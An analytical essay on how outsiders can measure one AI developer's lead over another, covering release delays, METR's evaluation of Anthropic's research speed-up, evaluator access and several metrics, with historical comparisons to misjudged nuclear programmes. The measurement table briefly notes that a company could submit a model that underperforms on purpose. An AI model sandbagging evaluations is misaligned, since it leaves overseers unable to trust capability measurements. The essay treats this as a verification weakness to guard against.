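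Testers can reduce this error by giving every model the same allowance, but they have to choose whether to set it in tokens or dollars. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens. A full run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. An equal-cost comparison might therefore show a shorter lag. But a government that fears a well-funded rival would care more about the best each model can do at any price.

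More tests, private questions and equal effort can make scores more accurate, but they cannot correct for how long a company had each model before releasing it. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing at American companies could add about a month to the true lag, because their models are older than Chinese ones when they are released. Starting on February 24, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview, six weeks before the company announced it, and outsiders know that date only because Anthropic published it.

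## What outsiders cannot see

That six-week head start can distort comparisons because companies wait different lengths of time before announcing their models, so a company can look behind when it is ahead. If they all waited equally long, every date would be late by the same amount and the lags between companies would still be right.

### How release delays can reverse the order

Suppose two companies each train a model that reaches 100 points on some scale.

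| | Finishes training | Releases the model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 1 March | 1 April | 1 month |
| **Company B** | 1 February | 1 July | 5 months |

Company B is three months behind Company A by release date, but it reached 100 points a month before Company A did. The lag corrected for release delays is the lag in release dates plus the apparent leader's delay, minus the follower's. Here that gives 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, and the negative result means that Company B is ahead.

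The same correction can also lengthen a lead. If an American company holds its models for three months before release and a Chinese company holds its models for one, an apparent lead of four months is really six.

A model can remain unreleased for several months after training. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models in a report on November 5, 2026. Anthropic had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The oldest had been finished for at least three months by then.

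In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still holding back Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 to be the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks, though it seemed slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a whole attack. A ranking of publicly available models would have put OpenAI clearly first in hacking, even though the two companies were about level.

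Google's position changed even more in October. Its best released model was well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's on the new Artificial Analysis index. Google then announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first, but Mowshowitz complained in *AI #192* that nobody could use it yet. Google was third or first, depending on whether a model counts before its release.

### Results from unreleased models

Companies sometimes show what an internal model can do without releasing it. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which an unreleased model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a computer-checked proof. According to MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026), the main paper constructs "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly.

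Such a result is hard to fake because others can check the proof. The Russian outlet 72news, citing Nature, reports that one of the constructions has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The internal model is therefore at least good enough at mathematics to produce this result. But OpenAI chose the subject and the date, and a proof does not show when the model finished training or how good it is at anything else.

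A rival's silence is even harder to interpret. 72news also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had obtained similar results and decided not to publish them. If he used an Anthropic model, the two companies were closer than their publications suggest. Hidden progress changes the order of a race only if one company is hiding more than another.

A company's next product may also have little to do with the model it has just demonstrated. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5 soon, but GPT-5 was unrelated to the Olympiad model, and nothing like that model would come out for months.

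### Methods, chips and staff

A company can also be ahead in ideas that it has not yet used in a large model. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out of a project called RLSlow. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist writes that the project's first convincing results came in mid-2023. OpenAI did not release the reasoning model o1 until September 2024. No test of its public models in 2023 could have revealed this lead. A promising method may fail in a larger model, so even insiders may not know how much such a lead is worth.

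Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power more easily than they can tell how the company uses it. If two companies have 100,000 chips each, and one uses 70% of them to serve customers while the other uses 40%, the second has twice as many left for research. The company with fewer customers may therefore be improving its models faster. Companies can also use far more computing power when they run their own models than customers pay for. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates the difference at something like 10,000 times. Even a released model may therefore do more for its developer than outside tests suggest.

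It is just as hard for outsiders to see how a company divides its staff. During its current delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). How much this slows the company depends on how many people still work on capabilities, and on how much of their work AI now does.

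### How much AI speeds up research

The best outside evidence on that question is METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, and figures on computing power. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

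METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace.

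When progress is faster, each month of release delay hides more of it. At twice the old rate, a model three months newer than the public one is ahead by what used to be six months of progress. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, it is ahead by about four to nine months' worth.

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. They gave these estimates in informal polls and put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who finishes a task sooner may still have to wait for an experiment or a decision.

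Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Its full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, because a report meant to measure a lead could help rivals close it. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

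The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. He points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he gets a speed-up of only 1.4. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders cannot see that evidence to judge for themselves.

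The index could overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. But METR notes that AI's mathematics scores have not been rising much faster, even as models have solved famous open problems.

METR's figure also does not show who is ahead, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

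OpenAI has published different measures of its own research. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours. These figures cannot be converted into a speed-up to compare with Anthropic's.

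### Ways of measuring the hidden part

Five kinds of measurement could narrow this uncertainty.

| Measurement | What it would reveal about a lead | What it would miss | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Which internal models exist, how good they are and when training ended | Companies that don't admit evaluators | The company, by keeping a project out of sight |
| Reports on internal models | The capabilities that a company acknowledges | Models newer than the report | The company, which writes the report |
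| Time horizons | Which company's models can complete longer tasks | Messy work and untested models | The company, by submitting a weaker model, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Perplexity | Progress in pretraining, even before release | Gains from later training | The company, by training on the test text |
| Computing-power accounts | How much research a company can afford to run | Better methods | The company, by relabelling research as something else |

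### Embedded evaluators

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This arrangement is separate from the November assessment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

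Evaluators with this access could find the dates needed to correct for release delays. They would have more trouble judging how fast a company will improve next, because they cannot see a model's architecture, or basic design. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. Those on its lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

To measure a lead, someone also has to look inside at least two companies. For *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, summarised on the site Backlist, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the joint report. An evaluator like METR may know the companies' ranking better than they do, but may not be free to publish it. The companies could let it tell a government only the ranking and the approximate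 lag, which would reveal much less about their methods than a full report.

Evaluators' limited independence is another weakness. Companies choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that reports unwelcome findings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. All the developers METR lists as past partners are American, so its work is more useful for ranking American companies than for measuring the lead over China.

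### Reports on internal models

A company can describe its internal models without giving outsiders access to them. Anthropic publishes risk reports that include a section on how far AI automates its research. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

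The next report, in August, stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The two figures are compatible, but a reader of the August report could easily have imagined a much lower one, so a report can mislead readers about a lead even if none of its numbers are false.

Scores in such reports may not be comparable between companies either. Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and has few links to Epoch's public data. In notes on the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Hugo Bowne therefore warns against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with public ones. The date a model finished training is simpler to report and harder to distort. If every company published it, anyone could correct the measured lag between companies for release delays once the models came out.

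### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement puts models from different companies on one scale. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then test how often a model completes tasks of each length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model may need much more or less time.

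The follower's lag is the number of doublings between its horizon and the leader's, multiplied by the time a doubling takes. If the leader's horizon is 16 hours, the follower's is 8 hours and horizons double every four months, the follower is four months behind.

Time horizons are imprecise for the best models because few tasks are long enough to test them, so a handful of successes or failures can change the result greatly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a model whose horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. That is a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which would take about 15 months at the same speed. Some of the error affects all models equally, so a comparison between two models is less uncertain than this, but it is still too uncertain to rank companies that are weeks apart.

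The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in practice at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so Naam could not make the same comparison for it. Records of real research work would be more useful than a benchmark for predicting how fast a company will improve, but the company keeps those records and decides what counts as a success.

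### Perplexity

OpenAI wants companies to publish perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to 47%.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics that researchers had thought about for years. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

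Perplexity is an attractive measure of a lead because a company can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, long before a release. OpenAI's graph includes an internal model that is better than any it has released. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the graph shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

Laboratories are hard to compare, as Pachocki concedes, because they test on different texts, train on different data, and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,200-byte passage equally well, so that the values of −ln(p) add up to 240 for each. If one model divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the second has 0.60, which looks far better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same result, 0.20.

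In one direct comparison, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way, as Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman explains in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. METR published its pre-release evaluation of Sol on June 26, about five months before Microsoft gave its figure. But that is the lag between disclosures, and Microsoft may have finished pretraining earlier.

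Perplexity also does not measure what a model gains after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is much more capable. A company that learned to train reasoning models before its rivals would gain a large lead that perplexity would not show. No model can reach a score of zero, because part of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible score, which is unknown, smaller improvements will mean larger leaps in ability, so a gap of 0.01 will not always represent the same lead in months.

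A company could exaggerate its lead by training on the test text, or understate it to stay under a limit by reporting an older model. OpenAI's published figures use its own internal code, which outsiders cannot test on without its permission. Evaluators could reduce the problem by writing new text, keeping it secret and running every company's newest model on it themselves, but they would still need to know which model was the newest.

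### Computing-power accounts

An account of a company's computing power would record how many chips the company has and how much chip time it spends on training, experiments, safety work and serving customers. It would show whether a company that had promised to slow down was still running as many experiments as before.

A company's accounts of its compute use would be a poor measure of its lead. METR's finding that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up means that two companies with identical accounts could be improving at very different rates. A company could also abuse the categories by recording an experiment on its latest model as safety work. Inspectors would have to look at samples of the work to detect this.

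Total computing power is harder to falsify than how it is divided among uses. Chipmakers know what they have sold, cloud providers know what they have rented out, and large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. A government can therefore estimate a foreign rival's computing power without its cooperation, but cannot learn from the outside how the rival uses it.

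## What nuclear programmes show about misjudged leads

In the late 1940s, American analysts could estimate how much uranium ore the Soviet Union had, but they could not see what its scientists were doing with it. They predicted that the first Soviet atomic bomb would come almost four years later than it did. Governments have misjudged other nuclear and missile programmes too, sometimes by thinking a rival was far behind when it was not, and sometimes by fearing a rival that had hardly started.

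| Rival | Estimate | Truth | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1939–44 | Could build an atomic bomb first | Decided against a large programme in 1942 | Allied intelligence |
| Soviet Union, 1948–49 | First atomic bomb most likely in mid-1953 | Tested one in August 1949 | An American aircraft collected radioactive debris |
| Soviet Union, 1958 | Hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1960–61 | A handful | Satellite photographs |
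| Iraq, 1990 | First bomb around 1995 | Possible by 1993 | Defectors and UN inspectors |
| Iraq, 2003 | Rebuilding its nuclear programme | No sign of rebuilding since 1991 | Searches after the invasion |

### Rivals that were not racing

Many of the scientists who built the American atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Germany seemed likely to stay ahead. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and eight months later Hitler decided against a German one.

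*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons for the German decision. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. Germany needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

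The CIA historian Steury (2005) disagrees about how far the Germans got, remarking in passing in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. This is hard to accept, because Heisenberg's team never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which the Americans had done in December 1942.

The discovery that Germany had no bomb programme to deter changed the American project very little. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, learned this from a British colleague in autumn 1944 and resigned. Officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. No other scientist left for that reason, even though, according to one of Belfield's readers, Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had access to the same information. The United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

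The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a similar mistake. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He recalled that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred such missiles by 1960–61. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off.

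According to Ellsberg, new intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. Another American estimate from that year put the Soviet figure at 10 to 25 launchers, still far below earlier estimates of several hundred. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but his government had decided in 1958 not to build a large force, although it could have built many more. Ellsberg concluded that his colleagues had misjudged Soviet aims as well as the number of Soviet missiles.

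A few years earlier there had been a "bomber gap". American estimates from 1954 to 1957 put the Soviet long-range bomber fleet in the hundreds, and the United States expanded its own to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of its main new bomber in 1956 and never built more than 93.

Belfield concludes that the Americans sped up dangerous technologies to beat rivals who were not racing. He thinks the fear of Germany brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade, and the fear of a missile gap brought large missile forces forward by about five years, though both figures are guesses about what would otherwise have happened. He advises finding out whether a rival is racing before starting a crash programme, and being suspicious when the evidence is secret. In 1961, officials gave the finding that there was no missile gap a classification above "Top Secret", which prolonged belief in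 the gap.

A reader named Christian replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight. In 1941 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb, he argued, and such a bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified the American programme. Belfield largely accepts this and thinks the scientists were arguably right to start, but says better intelligence in 1942 would have been very valuable. He also finds it striking that learning the truth, in 1944 and again in 1961, did not stop the build-up. If he is right, a leader who discovers that its lead is long may not slow down, because by then many people and organisations depend on the programme.

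Belfield wrote this to warn AI researchers. He feared they would come to believe in an "AGI gap" with China and call for a national crash project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level ability. Two years later, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language account of a *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that Amodei has compared himself to Szilárd.

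### Rivals that were closer than they seemed

In its first forecast of a Soviet bomb, in October 1946, the CIA expected one between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate. In July 1948, the CIA told President Truman in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 the most probable.

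The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, 13 months after that memorandum. The memorandum's most probable date for a bomb was five years away, more than four times the actual wait. The CIA had repeated the forecast five days before the test. Burr recounts in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that its analysts repeated it again in September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test.

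The analysts relied too much on one input, uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1–2% uranium. Western countries also restricted exports of equipment for producing uranium. The analysts thought this would hold the Soviet programme back for years. The British reasoned in the same way and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals that were good enough for a bomb, though poor by American standards.

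By June 1947, CIA analysts had evidence against the forecast. An informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany had reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made 3–5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody needed so much of it for anything else. The shipments were enough to produce about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for such a large project, though they could have concluded that their ore estimate was too low.

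Forecasts that China will stay far behind in AI also rely heavily on one input, advanced chips, and on export controls. Chips are easier to count than undiscovered ore, but the count can mislead in the same way if a rival needs fewer of them than expected. Unusually good Chinese models would then be evidence against the estimate, as the calcium was.

The CIA's analysts also used something like a calendar lag to forecast the Soviet bomb. In June 1947 they thought the Soviet Union had at best a small reactor like the one the Americans had started up in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb. If the Soviet Union went equally fast, it would have one in January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit. The first Soviet test came only about four months before that date, so the analysts' worst case was much more accurate than their best guess.

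Even the worst case left out some Soviet advantages. Soviet scientists had information the Americans had published after the war, secrets from spies and the help of captured German specialists. They also knew that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known when they started. This diffusion shortened the American lead, even though the United States had tried hard to prevent it.

The Americans discovered the test through luck and preparation when, on September 3, 1949, a weather aircraft on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on special paper filters. Some senior officials refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. The National Security Archive quotes the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, as saying "I don't think we were taken by surprise", because the error was only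 a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the forecast, but anyone who had planned around the most probable date was wrong by almost four years.

Analysts underestimated Iraq for a similar reason. In 1990 American analysts thought that Iraq might make one crude device in under a year with a crash effort but was 5 to 10 years from producing bombs in series, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). After Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, UN inspectors found a secret programme with about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

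Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The British government's Iraq Inquiry cites an assessment that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993 had it not been for the Gulf War, two years earlier than analysts had thought before the war.

Outside experts had been looking for centrifuges, which separate heavier and lighter uranium atoms by spinning a gas. Iraq was working on centrifuges, but it relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, in which strong magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. The Americans had used this method during the Second World War, found it slow and inefficient, and abandoned it, so few people thought anyone would try it again. It was good enough for Iraq, which had plenty of cheap electricity,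 started from unclassified American data, and made the machines more reliable with modern computer controls.

How close Iraq was to having a bomb is still uncertain. Its main plant had room for 70 separators, but only 8 were running when the war began, and they performed well below their design level. Iraq declared that the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched on average to 4%. With all 70 separators working as designed, the plant could have made enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year, but Davis and Kay do not know whether Iraq would have managed this. The 1993 date assumes that most things would have gone well.

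After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned a faster route to one or two bombs, using highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its research reactors, which international inspectors were monitoring. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would have finished no sooner than 1991. According to figures from the Federation of American Scientists, the unused fuel contained about 12.6 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind needed for a uranium bomb. According to an American estimate from the time, quoted in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq would have needed six months to a year to build a device from such material, though one too big for a missile. The warning about a single crude device was therefore reasonable, even though American intelligence had missed most of the larger programme.

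After 1991, the analysts overcorrected. The Iraq Inquiry found that the shock of these discoveries led British intelligence to judge Iraq's potential on a "worst case" basis. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly because they believed it was rebuilding its weapons programmes. The US government's WMD Commission reported that the American search team found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

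### What the errors have in common

These cases cannot show whether governments usually overestimate or underestimate their rivals, because people remember them for the mistakes. A reader named Stefan made this objection to Belfield, who had mentioned the Soviet bomb only in passing and drawn no lesson from it. Belfield replied that he had never claimed a general pattern, and that he wanted people who feel they are in a race to stop and check.

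Analysts who feared a German bomb or a missile gap assumed that the rival would do everything it could. Those who underestimated the Soviet Union and Iraq assumed that a shortage or a poor method would stop the rival from succeeding. Whether a rival wants to race and whether it can are separate questions, and a government can get both wrong at once.

Both questions apply to China. Its AI companies are clearly competing, since they release better models every few months. It is less clear whether the Chinese government would commit national resources to overtaking the United States, and American officials who assume it would may be repeating the mistake made about Germany. Americans could also underestimate how far Chinese companies can get with fewer chips, as they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply.

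The Soviet case also shows how large a safety margin may have to be. If American leaders had started work in July 1948 that depended on the United States remaining the only nuclear power, and had allowed themselves only half of the five years in the forecast, they would have planned for 30 months but had only 13.

### From years to weeks

Iran's nuclear programme shows how a state that is years from having the material for a bomb can come within weeks of it. Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90% (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, 2026).

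These percentages give a misleading picture of the effort. Uranium at 5% seems to be hardly on its way to 90%, but most of the work is already done. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, which depend on how much material goes in and comes out and how thoroughly the process separates it:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P is the mass of the enriched product, W is the mass of the waste and F is the mass of the starting material, all in kilograms. The small letters are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V gives a value to each mixture:

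V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an equal mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the total value of the two outputs minus the value of the input. The masses must also balance, so F = P × (p − w) / (f − w) and W = F − P.

A plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste needs 218.2 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, and it produces 217.2 kilograms of waste. The separative work is 1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 units. The table compares this with starting from already enriched material.

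| Starting material | Share left in the waste | Kilograms needed | Separative work | Time with the same plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 0.3% | 218 | 193 | 1 year |
| Enriched to 5% | 0.711% | 21 | 43 | 12 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 20% | 1.75 | 2 | 4 days |

The work falls so quickly because most of it is removing uranium-238, and less of that remains at each stage. Making the 21 kilograms of 5% uranium takes about 150 units, so a state that has it has already done more than three-quarters of the work. The last row also assumes that the state is in a hurry and throws away waste that is still 20% uranium-235.

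A state that stockpiles enriched uranium does part of the work of making a bomb in advance. It can build the stock slowly over years, openly and for civilian purposes, and finish quickly later. With the same number of centrifuges, starting from uranium enriched to 60% instead of natural uranium cuts the time it needs to finish from a year to four days.

### Iran's breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, once it decided to. American governments have used it to judge how much warning they would have. Their estimates for Iran changed as follows.

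| Date | American estimate | What Iran would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | 2–3 months | Material for one bomb |
| Under the deal | At least a year | Material for one bomb |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks | Material for one bomb |
| Summer 2025 to May 2026 | 9–12 months | A bomb |

Iran began enriching uranium in 2006 and started making 20% material in 2010. The 2015 deal lengthened its breakout time by cutting the number of working centrifuges and requiring Iran to get rid of about 98% of its low-enriched uranium, leaving 300 kilograms at 3.67%, according to Ynet's *Trump claims nuclear deal exit stopped Iran bomb, but facts say otherwise*. That stockpile would contain at most 11 kilograms of uranium-235, about half of the 22.5 kilograms in a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, which is usually taken to be about 25 kilograms. Iran would have had to enrich more natural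 uranium to make up the difference, which is slow.

The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran returned to 20% enrichment in 2021 and later went to 60%. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, gave the estimate of one or two weeks in July 2024. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium. If it takes 1.75 kilograms of this uranium to make one kilogram of weapons-grade material, the stockpile would yield about 252 kilograms. This agrees with the UN nuclear agency's warning that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

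Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. They attacked again from February 2026. i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign* reports that in May, American intelligence still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a nuclear weapon, the same as the summer before. It adds that the estimate would probably not change unless someone seized or destroyed Iran's highly enriched uranium. That uranium had probably survived the bombing, and with it the enrichment work Iran had already done.

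The estimates that Iran was two weeks away and, later, almost a year away cannot be compared directly, because the first was for the material for a bomb and the second was for a finished weapon. A state that has the material must still turn it into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that go off at exactly the right moment. Iraq was struggling with the detonators and capacitors for this in 1991. The American estimate for Iraq, six months to a year once it had the uranium, is similar to the later one for Iran. Fitting a bomb to a missile takes longer still.

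Since the bombing, outsiders have known less about Iran's position. Before June 2025, inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iranian sites almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency could not say where the 440.9 kilograms and a further 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium were, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. Iran has also never let the agency inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). There is no verified evidence that Iran has moved closer to a bomb since June 2025.

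The formula shows why one unseen plant matters so much. Suppose a plant could make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material from natural uranium in a year. A hidden plant a tenth that size would need ten years, too long to be much use, but only about six weeks if it started with uranium already enriched to 60%. Davis and Kay noted in 1992 that even 1,000 centrifuges are relatively easy to hide.

An earlier pause had a related loophole. Iran agreed in November 2003 to stop enriching uranium and let inspectors verify the halt, but by July 2004 it had resumed making centrifuge parts, according to CNN's *Iran’s Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026). It could therefore end the pause able to enrich faster than before, much as an AI company could collect chips while its training was on hold.

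### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers also have stored effort. A company that stops training keeps its chips, data, engineers and existing models. A follower that already has a strong pretrained model may need only a new method for the later stages, and DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Stealing a leader's trained parameters would skip the longest part of the work, as Iraq planned to do by using its reactor fuel.

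The last stage of AI development could also be fast if models take over more of the research. A government that extrapolated from a rival's past speed would then overestimate how much warning it would have.

But uranium gets easier to enrich near the end because of the physics of mixtures, and this need not be true of other technologies. The 193 units are also the same for every country and every method. AI has no such number, because better methods keep lowering the computing power that a given capability takes, and nobody knows how much it will take to reach a capability that no model has yet. A developer therefore cannot tell whether it has done three-quarters of the work or a tenth of it, and the last tenth may be the hardest.

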